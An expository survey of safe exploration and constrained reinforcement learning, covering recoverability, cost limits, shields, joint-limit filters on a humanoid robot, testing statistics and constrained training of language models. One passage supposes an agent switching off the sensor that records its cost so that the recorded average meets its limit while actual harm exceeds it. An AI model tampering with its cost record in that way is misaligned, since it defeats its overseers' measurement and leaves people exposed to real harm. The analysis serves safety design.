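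*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to recover. Moldovan and Abbeel observed that most exploration algorithms with strong guarantees assume the agent can get from any state to any other. This is rarely true of physical systems, because they can break. Someone learning to fly a model helicopter therefore lifts it barely off the ground, sets it down again, and goes higher only once the controls are familiar.

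In Moldovan and Abbeel's definition, the agent starts from a home state and explores until someone recalls it at a random time. Its exploration policy is safe at level $\delta$ if some return policy then brings it home with probability at least $\delta$. This probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in, so one return policy has to serve for all the environments it considers possible. If the way home is up in one possible environment and left in another, a way home certainly exists, but the agent may not know which one to take. Moldovan and Abbeel reject requiring return with probability one as too restrictive, since most environments have some tiny chance of a fatal run of bad luck.

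Deciding whether a safe policy exists at a given level is NP-hard in general. Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter test that it can compute efficiently. It plans in the average of the possible worlds and adds a negative correction for each action on which those worlds disagree,

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb E\Big[\min\big(0,\ P(s'\mid s,a)-\mathbb E[P(s'\mid s,a)]\big)\Big],$$

where the expectations run over the possible worlds. Any policy that passes is safe at the required level, but some safe policies fail the test.

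In 2016, Amodei and colleagues included safe exploration in their list of concrete problems in AI safety. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning earned high rewards in these tasks but broke the cost limits. Methods with multipliers kept to the limits more consistently than constrained policy optimisation. One of Safety Gym's measures is the cost rate, a time average equal to the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps.

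### Accidents that vanish from the average

Costs confined to a finite stretch of time, including those from accidents, don't affect a long-run average. A robot that collides with something 1,000 times in its first 100,000 steps and never again has the same limiting cost rate, zero, as one that never collides. For the same reason, no finite record can prove that an agent has broken a sample-path constraint or that it will meet one.

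A designer can make a permanent failure count in the long-run average by making its cost permanent too. Suppose the cost is 0 at each step until the agent fails and 1 at every step afterwards. The expected long-run average cost then equals the probability that the agent ever fails. With a cost limit of 0.01, the expected-average constraint allows the agent to fail on up to 1% of runs, while the sample-path constraint requires that it never fail, with probability one.

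Both versions may be impossible to meet. If each step carries a one-in-a-million risk of failure whatever the agent does, the agent will eventually fail with probability one. At one step per second, it has a 63% chance of failing within about 12 days. The designer then has to choose a finite operating period and limit the probability of failure during it.

Yu, Bae and Lee's bounds on regret and violation also don't apply when failure has a permanent cost. The bounds require a weakly communicating MDP, but a failed agent can't return to its earlier states, so the MDP isn't weakly communicating unless every policy eventually fails. Multipliers don't help either, because after a failure they rise forever without effect, as in the irreversible gamble.

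### Two buttons

No algorithm could close this gap without more information. For example, an agent might have two buttons that it can't tell apart. One gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other destroys the agent. The agent can also wait, which gives no reward.

Suppose the left button is fatal in one possible world and the right button is fatal in another. Until the first press, the agent observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Let $p_L$ and $p_R$ be the probabilities that it presses left first and right first. Its risk of destruction is at least $p_L$ in the world where left is fatal and at least $p_R$ in the other. If it is certain to press a button, $p_L + p_R = 1$, so the risk is at least a half in one of the worlds.

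To keep the risk at or below $\varepsilon$ in both worlds, the agent needs $p_L\le\varepsilon$ and $p_R\le\varepsilon$. In the world where the left button is fatal, it earns a reward only if it presses right first, so its expected long-run reward is at most $p_R\le\varepsilon$. The same bound of $\varepsilon$ holds in the other world. An agent that accepts a 1% risk can therefore expect to earn at most 0.01 per step, while the best feasible policy in either world earns 1.

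Moldovan and Abbeel's computable test is even stricter. A press has a 50% chance of survival in the average world, and adding the correction for disagreement, −0.5, gives the press a score of zero.

Yu, Bae and Lee's agent can start without knowing the transition probabilities and still do well because its assumptions guarantee that it can recover from any action. Where mistakes are permanent, the agent needs some knowledge in advance. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) notes that its own method and several earlier methods for staying safe while learning rely on some similarity between states and actions. The agent can then use what it learns in one state to infer something about states it hasn't visited.

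*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses this idea for a simulated rover on a 120-by-70-metre patch of Martian terrain. The rover avoids steep slopes, which it predicts from the slopes it has already measured, and checks that it will have a safe way back. Without the second check, it soon reached a place from which it had no safe path to its next target. When it checked for a way back but not for steep slopes, it wrongly classified every state as reachable. With both checks, it explored the flat area around a crater without entering it.

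*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls safe exploration without prior knowledge generally ill-posed. Its theorem assumes at least one policy that is safe, with a margin, under every model the agent initially considers possible. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the policies it can reach from this starting point through a continuous path of safe policies. If a better policy can be reached only through unsafe ones, the agent may never find it.

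### What the recorded cost leaves out

Even when every mistake is reversible, the theorems cover only a recorded cost in an environment with fixed probabilities. Moving a policy from a simulator to a real machine changes those probabilities. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) tested a walking policy on a humanoid robot. Training discouraged violations by ending episodes at random after they occurred. The policy broke the robot's limits 3.14 times per second in simulation and 10.04 times per second on the real robot. The manufacturer's model had the robot's mass wrong by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of its weight, and the researchers could only partly correct this. About a tenth of the violations on the real robot involved joint speeds, which the training hadn't limited.

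An agent that keeps updating its multipliers has some protection against such changes. The bound of $\lambda_{i,K}/(\eta K)$ on its average shortfall follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds in any environment. But the proof that the multipliers stay small assumes that the environment doesn't change. If a door jams and the patrol robot can no longer reach $R_1$, the multiplier for $R_1$ rises by about 0.17 per epoch while the door stays shut. The robot can't meet its requirement, but its operator can use the rising multiplier as an early warning.

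No such warning appears when the measure is wrong. Suppose at most 5% of a model's responses may be harmful, and the scorer misses half of the harmful ones. When 8% are harmful, the recorded share is 4%, so the multiplier falls. If the scorer instead flags 10% of harmless responses, the recorded share never drops below 10%, even when no response is harmful, so the multiplier rises indefinitely. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) found this problem in the training of vision-language models, which take text and images as input. The bias of an off-the-shelf scorer, rather than the budget, controlled the multiplier.

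An agent that can alter the cost record presents a harder problem, because tampering can increase its weighted reward. Suppose the multiplier is 3 and the agent's work incurs a cost of 1 per step. If the agent can switch off the sensor that records this cost, it gains 3 units of weighted reward per step, and the recorded average meets the limit. The guarantee then applies only to the recorded cost, even if the actual harm exceeds the limit. Higher multipliers increase the gain from tampering, so the agent must not be able to alter the record.

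### How much do clean trials prove?

Records from deployed systems often combine many agents. Suppose the accident rates of 1,000 robots in a fleet may average at most one per 1,000 hours of operation. If 990 robots have half an accident per 1,000 hours and the other ten have 50, the fleet averages 0.995 and meets the limit. People who work beside one of those ten robots face fifty times the permitted rate, so a limit meant to protect them has to apply to each robot.

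Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If each independent trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which drops below 5% once $p$ is above about $3/n$. So 3,000 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, a system that runs a million times a year could fail 1,000 times. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

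The trials also have to be independent and test the same policy. A thousand robots running the same software may all fail in the same unusual situation, so their clean records are weaker evidence than a thousand independent trials. An agent that learns during deployment changes its policy, so its earlier trials tested a different policy from the one it now follows.

Estimating safety during training also takes many simulated episodes. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula for the number each policy update needs. If episode costs lie between −1 and 1, estimating the average to within 0.01 with a failure probability of 0.001 takes about 170,000 episodes. Estimating which way to change a neural network takes far more. The paper reports that its experiments use fewer episodes than the formula requires. Its policies ran on a real humanoid and a real drone, but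 its reported violation rates come from simulation.

### Shields and fallback policies

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that could lead to a violation. According to *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), classical shields need a model of at least the safety-relevant part of the environment's behaviour. For the two buttons, the model would have to specify which one is fatal.

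Goodall and Belardinelli's own shield relies on a backup policy trained only to avoid unsafe states. The shield allows the agent's proposed action at step $t$ if taking it and then following the backup policy would eventually lead to an unsafe state with probability below a threshold $\varepsilon_t$. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

Following the backup leaves its expected risk unchanged, and each accepted action adds at most $\varepsilon_t$. The probability of ever failing is therefore at most the backup's risk at the start plus the sum of all the thresholds. On an endless run, this sum stays finite only if the thresholds shrink. With $\varepsilon_t=0.006/t^2$, they add up to just under 0.01, but at step 1,000 the shield accepts only actions that add a risk of at most six in a billion. Any action that adds a fixed positive risk eventually becomes unavailable, so an agent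 can keep working forever only if it has useful actions whose added risk is zero or keeps falling.

The guarantee also depends on whether the shield has the exact transition probabilities. If it does, it protects the agent from the first step of training. If it has to estimate them from data, its guarantee is statistical. A third version estimates the risks directly, without a model. Goodall and Belardinelli prove only that these estimates converge, and until they do, the shield may let a dangerous action through.

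Muraccioli and colleagues put a similar safeguard, a safety filter, on their humanoid. It works on the physics of each joint. If a joint moves at speed $v$ and its limit is $v_{\max}$, the filter allows an acceleration of at most

$$\lambda\,(v_{\max}-v),$$

where $\lambda$ is here a fixed setting and not a multiplier. The permitted acceleration shrinks to zero as the joint approaches its limit. Similar conditions cover joint positions and collisions, and the motors have torque limits. Four hundred times a second, the filter looks for the motion closest to the policy's command that satisfies all these conditions.

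The filter reduced violations on the real robot from 10.04 to 0.80 per second and eliminated them in simulation. The remaining violations were all of speed limits and came from errors in the robot's model. If the real acceleration can exceed the planned one by up to $\bar\delta$, a joint that starts within its speed limit can exceed that limit by up to $\bar\delta/\lambda$. A second version of the filter, which relied more on the model, had 1.32 speed violations per second, more than the 1.05 without any filter. Each test lasted only about a minute, so these rates are rough.

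Staying within the joint limits didn't prevent the robot from falling. In simulated fast walking, every run with the unfiltered policy ended when the robot exceeded a joint limit or collided with itself, after a median of 2.59 seconds. With the better version of the filter, runs lasted a median of 3.10 seconds and all ended in a fall. On uneven ground, the conditions sometimes conflicted, leaving no permitted motion. The robot then switched to damping its movements or to the original policy with capped torques, neither of which has a formal guarantee.

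### Where multipliers still help

Multipliers that keep adapting are suitable for limits on quantities such as energy use, but they respond too late to prevent a fatal fall, because a multiplier rises only after the agent has incurred a cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy may violate its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting, and that physical systems often need other safeguards too.

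The multiplier may also overshoot. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute oscillations and frequent violations partly to the delay between a change in the multiplier and its effect. They replaced the usual update with a control-engineering method that estimates and compensates for disturbances, which reduced violations by up to 74%.

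*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares multipliers with an override on tasks in which an agent chooses how long to wait before its next control action. On a pendulum task with a 1% limit on violations, the best saved policy of the agent with a multiplier had a violation rate of 7.95%. Its final policies averaged 43% and varied enormously between training runs. The agent with the override had no violations because the override replaced its action whenever a check predicted one. It also waited longer between control actions, which was the purpose of the task. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, the best policy with a multiplier had almost no violations, but many episodes under the final policies ended early, and the average cost didn't reflect this failure.

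A designer can combine the two methods. If a shield allows only actions after which the agent can still return, and the environment is otherwise stable, the remaining MDP can be weakly communicating. When it is, the long-run theorems apply inside the shield, where the agent can learn to manage its energy use or patrol times. But the agent becomes near-optimal only among the policies that the shield allows. For example, if the shield blocks both buttons, the agent gets no reward, and no other allowed policy would get more.

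### A car that learned on the track

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a test of learning on real hardware, in which an agent drove a remote-controlled race car, choosing an action 60 times a second. The car had to reach a target behind an obstacle made of tyres. The cost was kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit of 15 per episode permitted light contact but not a large crash.

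The car started with prior knowledge from 25,000 transitions, about seven minutes of driving, recorded under a safe but mediocre policy. The researchers used this data to train five neural-network models of the car's motion, and a new policy had to meet the cost limit under all five. The car learned for 75 episodes, and the researchers repeated the experiment three times. Its reward rose above that of the initial policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. A version that used only the average of the cost estimates had higher costs during learning.

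This evidence is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable because light contact with a tyre does no lasting harm and a motion-capture system outside the car measured the cost. The guarantee for *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* covers a version with a different kind of model, not neural networks. Even if the 225 episodes had been independent trials of one policy and none had exceeded the limit, they would only show that fewer than about 1.3% of episodes exceed it.

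### Language-model agents

Most recent constrained training of language models limits an expected average. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) limits the share of a model's attempts that break each of several rules. It estimates this share from each training batch and uses the estimate in the dual update. *SafeDojo* (2026) does the same for the average safety cost of robots controlled by vision-language models. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) combines request budgets, delays and penalties for failure in one constrained problem.

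Other work sets a limit for each task or uses no constraints. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an agent a hard budget for paid tools on every task. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a language model judges each of the agent's attempts, and the agent trains on a single combined reward. Neither method limits a long-run average over a single deployed agent's run.

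The standard training method adds a complication of its own. Group relative policy optimisation samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each by how far it lies from the group's average, measured in standard deviations. Suppose all the responses in a group earn the same task reward and differ only in their costs $c_i$, with average $\bar c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$. With multiplier $\lambda$, the score of response $i$ is

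$$\frac{-\lambda\,(c_i-\bar c)}{\lambda\,\sigma_c}=-\frac{c_i-\bar c}{\sigma_c}.$$

The multiplier cancels, so raising it from 0.1 to 10 changes nothing in this group. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by standardising the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers. *Safety as a Budget* also keeps the multiplier from cancelling and corrects the scorer's bias. Together these changes reduced harmful responses on held-out tests from 8.9% to 4.8%. Some tests were deliberate attacks, so these aren't rates for ordinary use.

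*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) used the method of Girgis and colleagues to train a model for simulated general practice. Before this training, the model missed 89.6% of the cases it should have referred to a specialist, and afterward it still missed 82.1%. The researchers capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable. Once the multiplier reaches its cap, further violations no longer increase the weight on safety, so the multiplier's size no longer bounds the average violation. The paper therefore claims no formal safety guarantee.

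*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) imposes a probability-one safety constraint on a language model, but only for single responses. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the budget method of *Sauté RL* as the model generates text. Each piece of unsafe text uses up some of the budget, and a search over possible continuations avoids those that would exhaust it. The theorem again needs an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget, but in practice Ji and colleagues use a large finite penalty, a learned estimate of future costs and a limited search. They measured safety rates of 100% for a model that already had safety training and 91.04% for one that had none.
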